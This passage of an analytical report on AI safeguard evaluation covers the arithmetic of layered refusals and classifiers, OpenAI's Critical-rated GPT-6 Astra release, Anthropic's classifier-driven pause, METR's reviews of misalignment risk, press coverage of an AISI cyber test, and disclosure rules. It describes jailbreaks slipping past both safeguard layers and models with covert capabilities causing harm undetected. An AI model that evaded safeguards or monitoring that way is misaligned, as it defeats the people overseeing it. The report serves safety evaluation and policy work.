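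Testers can measure the overlap by running the attacks that beat the refusal training through the classifiers. Out of 1,000 attacks, 80 would get past the refusals. The classifiers would miss about four of those 80 if the two safeguards failed independently, and 50 if their failures overlapped completely. A sample of 80 is enough to distinguish these extremes, but four misses would still be consistent with a true miss rate from about 2% to 12%.

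Two layers of safeguards can block less dangerous content together than either would alone. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to flag content on dangerous topics, and a slower, more thorough model then checks only the flagged content. If the classifier catches 98% of dangerous content and the second model blocks 97% of the dangerous content it receives, the pair blocks about 95%, because both must flag content before the system blocks it. OpenAI probably accepts this because running the second model on everything would be slow and expensive.

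The 10-attempt column represents a product that bans an attacker after 10 tries. An attacker with ten accounts would get 100 tries, so the 100-attempt column would apply instead. Real enforcement may also be slower or less certain than the example assumes. When an account reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI may add monitoring, block more strictly or suggest that the user apply for trusted access. It suspends or bans accounts only in more worrying cases.

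In one OpenAI test, attackers adapt over several messages, and Astra gets credit for a given number of attempts only if it withstands all of them. This is much more informative than an average refusal rate, but OpenAI runs the test on the model without its production safeguards. Results for the full system at each number of attempts would come closer to what a release decision needs.

### What the calculation leaves out

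Real attempts aren't independent. If an attacker uses one jailbreak 100 times, and it either always works or never does, the chance of success is about 0.4% with independent layers and 5% with complete overlap. But once someone publishes a working jailbreak, anyone who copies it succeeds 60% of the time on the first try. Attackers also learn from failures, so their later attempts are likely to be better.

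The example also assumes that the model performs equally well on every request that gets through. A jailbreak may confuse the model and lower its success rate well below 60%. Or the requests most likely to get through may be simple ones that the model does well but that cause little harm. The 60% figure is also only a lower bound.

A single success may not be enough to cause serious harm. Suppose an attacker needs five successes, one for each stage of a project. With complete overlap, the chance of getting all five in 100 attempts is 18%, compared with 95% for getting at least one. With independent layers, it is almost zero. This supports OpenAI's view that many small obstacles can stop a slow biological project, but only if the attacker needs the model's help at every stage.

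The calculation covers one attacker and doesn't account for how bad the outcome would be. A 2% chance of success per attacker is a much larger risk if ten thousand people attack the product than if ten do. The developer also has to consider what attackers could do with other models, and how quickly it would notice and fix a successful attack. The example doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. It is most useful for comparing two versions of the same safeguards, or for finding out which number most needs a better measurement.

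### Releasing a model at the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra was highly capable and, by OpenAI's account, had strong safeguards. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. By September 1, it believed the model had reached that level. It released Astra on September 3.

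OpenAI began strengthening Astra's safeguards while the rating was still uncertain. It encrypted saved copies of the model, tightened access to them and monitored all internal use where the model had tools. It also paused work that didn't comply. This is a sensible response to a lower bound, because a developer that waits for proof may spend weeks using a dangerous model without enough protection.

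The most direct evidence of Astra's ability came from attacks on real, hardened software. OpenAI gave the model a goal, source code and up to 64 helper agents, and let its experts supervise but not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, though on a build that lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke through the defenses of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

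It is unclear whether two targets count as "many". In separate tests by Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but none of the seven hardest, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. OpenAI still chose the Critical rating. That seems right, because a rating that is too low could lead the company to release a very dangerous model with weak protection, while one that is too high would cause some unnecessary blocks for legitimate users.

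The evidence on safeguards is harder for outsiders to judge. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but doesn't define that standard numerically. The company thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, so it aims to make them slow and costly to find. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership relied on an internal report on the safeguards, and the public summary omits details that could help attackers. The omission is reasonable, but it means the public has to trust OpenAI on the most important judgment, which is whether the safeguards are sufficient.

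OpenAI publishes separate results for Astra's refusals and its misuse monitors, so readers can't calculate how often both fail on the same request. Tests that attack the model and safeguards together are better evidence because they show directly whether an attack can get past both. Those tests found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then addressed. Whether the fixes are enough depends on how many attackers try and for how long, which no test before release can determine.

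OpenAI chose a limited release, first giving a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue. This makes a model's high ability easier to accept, as long as the vetting works.

### A pause because the filters weren't good enough

In November 2026, weak safeguards held up releases at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard "that we believe more capable models require". Johnson (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

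A more capable model raises the standard for classifiers, so the same classifiers can fall below it. If a new model in the invented example succeeded 90% of the time instead of 60%, the developer would have to lower *c*, the classifiers' miss rate on attacks that beat the refusal training, by a third to keep the attacker's chance per attempt the same. Even that might not be enough, since a more capable model may also be able to do more harmful things.

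The pause is easy to confuse with a second measure from the same essay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident prompted the delay. Johnson's article describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model, but in the passage it quotes, the release depends on better classifiers and has no fixed date. A developer could finish the six weeks with classifiers that still weren't good enough.

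Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Such limits would still be needed with better misuse classifiers, which are mainly meant to stop customers from getting harmful help. A misaligned model can cause harm inside the company even if every employee means well.

The pause shows that poor safeguard results can stop a release in practice, at a commercial cost. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic has chosen the right standard. The passage gives neither the classifiers' miss rate nor the rate they have to reach, so when releases resume, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the classifiers improved or the company relaxed its standard. Publishing a target in advance would remove most of that doubt without telling attackers how to beat the classifiers.

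### When low risk depends on low ability

A model with little dangerous ability can be safe to release even if its safeguards are poor, as in one of Bowen and colleagues' four scenarios. In the invented example, if the model succeeded in only 0.1% of attempts, an attacker facing no safeguards would succeed less often than one attacking a model that succeeded in 60% through two independent layers of safeguards.

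METR thought that Anthropic took roughly this position on misalignment. In its August report, Anthropic argued that risk was low because its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the skill to cause harm undetected), severe misalignment was unlikely to have escaped its notice, and its protections would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considered. If all three claims held, the conclusion would survive the failure of any one of them.

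*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. The reviewers didn't think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the private version also made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence had.

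If METR is right, the August conclusion won't hold for long, because each more capable model weakens the argument it mainly relies on, and the other arguments aren't strong enough to replace it. Anthropic acknowledges that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities could change suddenly with scale. A developer in this position needs to repeat its capability tests often and improve its safeguards before those tests show that it needs better ones.

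Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could find weak arguments in it but not evidence it had left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful only if the company recognizes when a model crosses it, and the review appeared on November 5, almost four months later.

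Outside reviews that arrive so late can correct the record but can't affect the original decision. Johnson reports that Anthropic has since brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture with access similar to an employee's. That could shorten the delay considerably, but the evaluators would still be advising Anthropic, which makes the final decision.

### Changes after the tests

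Developers often change a model or its filters after testing has begun, and the change may make only one of the two results out of date.

| Change | Safeguards-off result | Production result |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of the model | Repeat on a new helpful-only version | Repeat, and retrain any classifier that reads the model's internal activity |
| New or retrained classifier | Still valid | Repeat for that classifier and the full system |
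| New tool or longer working time | Repeat with the tool or extra time | Repeat for the full system |
| New access level with looser filters | Still valid | Test that level separately |
| Many more users | Still valid | Reconsider the likely number of attackers and attempts |

Under METR's template, the developer repeats the full assessment whenever the model's capabilities, tendencies, configuration or access to tools change materially. For its most capable models, it also repeats the assessment every six months, with a few exceptions. Someone has to decide which changes are material, and a change to the product can matter even if the weights stay the same. On September 29, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix about dots, always-on agents that run on the same model, to its system card. An agent that works continuously has more time to complete a harmful task,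 and more opportunities to exceed its instructions, than a model in a short chat.

When a change looks minor, testers can run the same set of attacks on the old and new configurations and compare the results. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a classifier's miss rate has risen from 5% to 8%, they would need about 1,060 attacks on each configuration. With 100 attacks on each, they would usually fail to notice the increase, even though it could raise an attacker's chance of success by more than half.

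## Reporting which version was tested, and what rules require

A test result applies to one version of a model, so whoever publishes the result has to identify the version. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 42% on 200 virology questions "with safeguards off". The developer may have tested a helpful-only model that answered every question and got 84 right. Or it may have turned off only the classifiers and tested a model that refused 80 questions and got 84 of the other 120 right. In the second case, the model was right on 70% of the questions it answered, and it could have scored anything from 42% to 82% if it had answered all 200.

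The developer could remove the ambiguity in a few sentences: "We tested the March 3 checkpoint with its classifiers off, its refusal training intact and no system prompt. It refused 80 of 200 questions and answered 84 correctly, with one attempt per question and no web search. The released model has had two more weeks of training and can search the web." A reader would then know that the score probably understates what the product could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

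### What a report should state

| Item | Detail needed | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The checkpoint's name or date, and how the developer made any helpful-only version | Readers credit the released model with another model's score |
| Layers | Whether refusal training, system prompt, each classifier, monitoring and bans were on or off | "Safeguards off" could mean almost any combination |
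| Refusals | The number for each set of tasks, and how graders scored them | A low score could mean low skill or frequent refusals |
| Elicitation | Tools, internet access, reasoning effort, attempts, time and cost | Readers can't tell how hard the testers tried |
| Help and errors | Hints, human supervision, and any access the model got by mistake | A success looks more independent than it was |
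| Difference from the release | Later training, new tools, and both versions' scores on the same harmless tasks | Readers can't judge whether the result carries over |

If the testers attacked the production configuration, the report should also state what type of account they used, any inside information they had, how many hours they spent, how many attempts they made, and whether the developer suspended account bans for them.

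Developers sometimes withhold details because the details could help attackers. This justifies keeping a working jailbreak or a dangerous protocol private, but a checkpoint date or a refusal count would help an attacker very little. As a fallback for sensitive results, Bowen and colleagues suggest that the company give its full methods and scores to a government institute, which would publish a summary. At a minimum, they want companies to state publicly whether a model crossed a given threshold. Even that statement should include the version tested and its refusal rate, because a model can stay below a threshold by refusing.

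### How the press handled one caveat

The AI Security Institute (AISI) put a prominent caveat in its technical report on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that two OpenAI models broke into. In the second sentence of the two-sentence abstract, AISI warns that the models' cyber safeguards were disabled and that the results don't reflect public deployment.

Seven news outlets ran the story under headlines that didn't mention that the safeguards were off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, came closest, with "safeguards off" in the line directly below the headline. EconoTimes mentioned it in the sixth paragraph. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) and Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) left it out of both the headline and the summary.

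Benchmark.pl ran the most misleading headline. Its Polish article *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had broken British security in five hours. ChatGPT is the product that the public uses, with its safeguards on, which is the one version that AISI said its results didn't describe.

Most of the headlines also gave the time as five hours, which was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Constantin reports that its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An attacker planning one attempt should expect something closer to the median.

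Few outlets covered the difference between the tested model and the released one. AISI tested a pre-release version from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched the model on November 17. A Chinese account of the Guardian's story, 凤凰网's *人类出题用了5个月，OpenAI前沿模型仅用5小时攻克英国最难网络安全测试* (2026), includes OpenAI's reply that it strengthened the protections on high-risk cyber help for the launch and vets users who want wider access. That reply is about safeguards and gives no reason to think that the released model is less skilled.

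Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that a result with safeguards off matters in the real world, though readers can make too much of the caveat and dismiss such results. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, the centre cited AISI's estimate that open-weight models usually trail the best models by four to six months. Models that anyone can download may therefore have similar hacking skills in 2027, and users will be able to remove their safeguards. That makes the test with safeguards off the more useful warning for a company defending its network.

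Testers can make a caveat harder for news outlets to drop by putting it in the same sentence as the result. "With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs" is only four words longer than the result alone. In its announcement, AISI instead put the caveat in the sentence after the result. AISI also didn't mention refusal training in the caveat, so even an outlet that copied it faithfully couldn't have told readers exactly which version AISI tested.

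### What developers disclose

Bowen and colleagues found in early 2025 that companies rarely reported testing their models both with and without mitigations. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute recorded how eight companies drew out their models' abilities in safety tests, including whether they reported using helpful-only versions. The two surveys covered somewhat different questions and different models, but together they give a rough picture of how reporting changed.

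| Developer | Early 2025 survey | Later 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Low-refusal" results, but none for the protected model | Helpful-only versions in weapons-related tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| OpenAI | Both kinds of result for o1 | Helpful-only versions of GPT-5, without saying for which tests |
| Google | No unprotected test of Gemini 1.5. Refusals had increased, but no rate given | Tools and repeated attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no helpful-only version |
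| Meta | One sentence on weapons risk for Llama 3.1, with no version stated | No methods given for Llama 4 |
| xAI | Not covered | No methods given for Grok-4 |
| DeepSeek | No safety evaluation for DeepSeek-V3 | No methods given for R1 |
| Alibaba | A brief test of harmful requests for Qwen2 | No methods given for Qwen3-Max |

The eighth company, Z.ai, gave no methods for GLM-4.6 either. So only two of the eight reported using a helpful-only version, and readers of OpenAI's card couldn't tell which scores came from that version. A company may have run tests that it didn't publish, so the lack of a report is weak evidence that it ran none, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to check.

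According to a second table from the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic ran the final rounds of safety tests on the same model version that it released. The table also lists helpful-only variants among the methods Anthropic used in its biology tests. Both statements can be true if different tests used different versions, but a reader who saw only the first would assume that every score came from the released model.

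In 2026, disclosure improved at the companies that already disclosed the most. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 explains which biology tests used a helpful-only snapshot, although it is imprecise about which version produced some of the scores. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published separate scores for the ordinary and helpful-only versions on its tests for the higher biology threshold. Readers can compare the two, which is better than a general statement that the company used helpful-only models "where relevant".

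xAI began reporting both kinds of result too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, gives "pre-mitigation" scores for dangerous abilities, including 54% on a test of virology troubleshooting where the human baseline is 22%. It also gives refusal results. The model complied with almost none of the harmful chat requests, and with 1% or 2% when users added a jailbreak. It completed 30% of explicitly malicious tasks when it worked as an agent.

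The card is still hard to interpret. xAI defines "pre-mitigation" as before it implements safeguards, and it counts refusal training among those safeguards. But it also says that results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless it states otherwise, and that checkpoint has had refusal training. xAI may have tested an earlier or helpful-only version without describing it, or it may have turned off only the input filter. The card also gives no refusal count for the capability tests. This omission probably matters little for multiple-choice questions, but it could matter for the hacking challenges, where the model succeeded 53% of the time.

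Results also depend on the choice of attack. In xAI's main safety table, jailbreaks placed in the system prompt almost never worked. In a separate automated audit, the model cooperated with misuse in 32% of scenarios when the system prompt encouraged it, twice the rate for Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to the model following system prompts more closely. The first table alone would make the model look much safer, so a report needs to describe its attacks as carefully as its model.

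Z.AI, a Chinese developer, helped write the 2026 framework that recommends worst-case tests for open-weight models. A framework only describes what a developer should test, so outsiders still need the scores and need to know which version of the model was tested.

### What outside evaluators receive

In early 2025, independent testers mostly worked with production versions. Charnock and colleagues (January 2026) include a helpful-only model in the most basic level of access. At this level, evaluators can send requests, read the answers and reasoning, switch classifiers on and off, and try several checkpoints, but they can't see inside the model or retrain it. Higher levels add fine-tuning, then full access to the model's internal activity.

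This ranking makes sense as a measure of how deeply an evaluator can inspect the model, but it doesn't capture how much the model could help someone cause harm. A helpful-only model behind an API is far more useful for that than the ordinary model, though it reveals no more about a company's trade secrets.

Hurel and colleagues have the same difficulty in their May 2026 report, which they based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rate the risks of each kind of access in a table that has no separate row for helpful-only models. For ordinary querying, they rate the risk of someone bypassing the safeguards as high and the risk of someone using the model to cause harm as medium. A helpful-only model has no safeguards left to bypass, so its risk of harmful use should presumably be rated higher. A separate row would help a developer decide how to protect an evaluator's account.

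Fear of misuse is only one reason developers hesitate to grant access. Hurel and colleagues emphasize intellectual property theft, and report that security concerns have made developers conservative about access in general. Google supported their project and developers took part in the workshops, so the report probably reflects the companies' worries well. Charnock and colleagues add that a company may fear for its reputation if evaluators publicly report alarming behavior. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, and a longer test can delay a launch.

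Not all of these reasons justify withholding a helpful-only model. Giving evaluators access through an API, without sharing the weights, already addresses most of the concern about stolen intellectual property. When Meta distributed the LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, the complete weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. To reduce the risk of misuse, the developer can protect the evaluator's account. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys and a check of the evaluator's security before access begins. Concern about reputation is the weakest reason, since alarming results are among the things an outside test is supposed to find.

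Staff time is limited, particularly at small developers, but preparing a helpful-only model for outsiders takes little extra work if the company has already made one for its own tests. Evaluators also need some information along with the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that the system prompt, for example, can show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it was instructed to avoid the subject.

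Longer access can make the results less accurate, because the developer may keep training the model while the evaluators work. After four weeks, they may have thoroughly assessed a version that differs from the one about to launch. The developer can reduce this problem by giving them the final checkpoint so they can briefly repeat the most important tests, and the evaluators should report both dates.

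### What the rules require

The European Union has the most specific rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies that sign it should do this.

Measure 5.2 of the Code's second draft would have required each developer to report how risky its model was "both with and without safety and security mitigations", and to compare the two. Bowen and colleagues, who wanted almost exactly this requirement, quoted the sentence while the Code was still in draft.

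Several provisions of the final Code bear on the same tests.

| Provision | What it asks of companies that sign |
|---|---|
| Measure 3.5 | Give external evaluators the model versions with the "fewest safety mitigations", and their reasoning, for monitoring after release |
| Appendix 3.2 | Draw out the model's abilities with methods that match what likely misusers could do |
| Appendix 3.3 | Test how well the mitigations work, including under attack |
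| Appendix 3.4 | Give evaluation teams suitable access and information, and usually at least 20 business days |

The table follows Charnock and colleagues' account of the Code, except for Appendix 3.2, where it follows the Future of Life Institute's summary. Appendix 3.3 calls for attacks on the safeguards, and Appendix 3.2 suggests a helpful-only test, because a model that refuses is a poor match for an attacker who can remove refusals. But a company could run both tests and satisfy the four provisions without reporting the two results side by side, which the draft sentence would have required.

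The Code is less clear about what evaluators must receive before a release, since Measure 3.5 concerns monitoring afterwards. Charnock and colleagues infer that companies probably owe evaluators the same versions beforehand, because the cost and security risk are about the same. Hurel and colleagues read the Code as promising unmitigated versions "where appropriate". Both readings favor access, but the Code doesn't define "appropriate" precisely, so a reluctant company could argue that access isn't appropriate in a particular case. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that their reading leaves room for disagreement.

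The 20-day period is the easiest requirement to check, and companies have fallen well short of it. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

As Bowen and colleagues note, Article 92 of the AI Act lets European authorities evaluate a model themselves through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. This means they don't have to rely entirely on the companies' cooperation. The authorities could use this power to request a helpful-only version, though someone would still have to make one if the developer hadn't.

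American state laws require less. The nearest equivalent Bowen and colleagues found in the United States was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed. It would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, but didn't explicitly require tests with and without mitigations. In 2025, California adopted a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. New York adopted its RAISE Act later that year. Both laws cover developers' safety plans and disclosures, but neither mentions a helpful-only test or specifies which version of a model developers must assess.

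A developer could therefore publish a summary in California based only on tests of a model that refuses dangerous requests. Legislators could fix most of this problem by requiring each published result to state which checkpoint was tested, which safeguard layers were on, and the refusal rate. They would not need to prescribe particular tests, which would soon go out of date.
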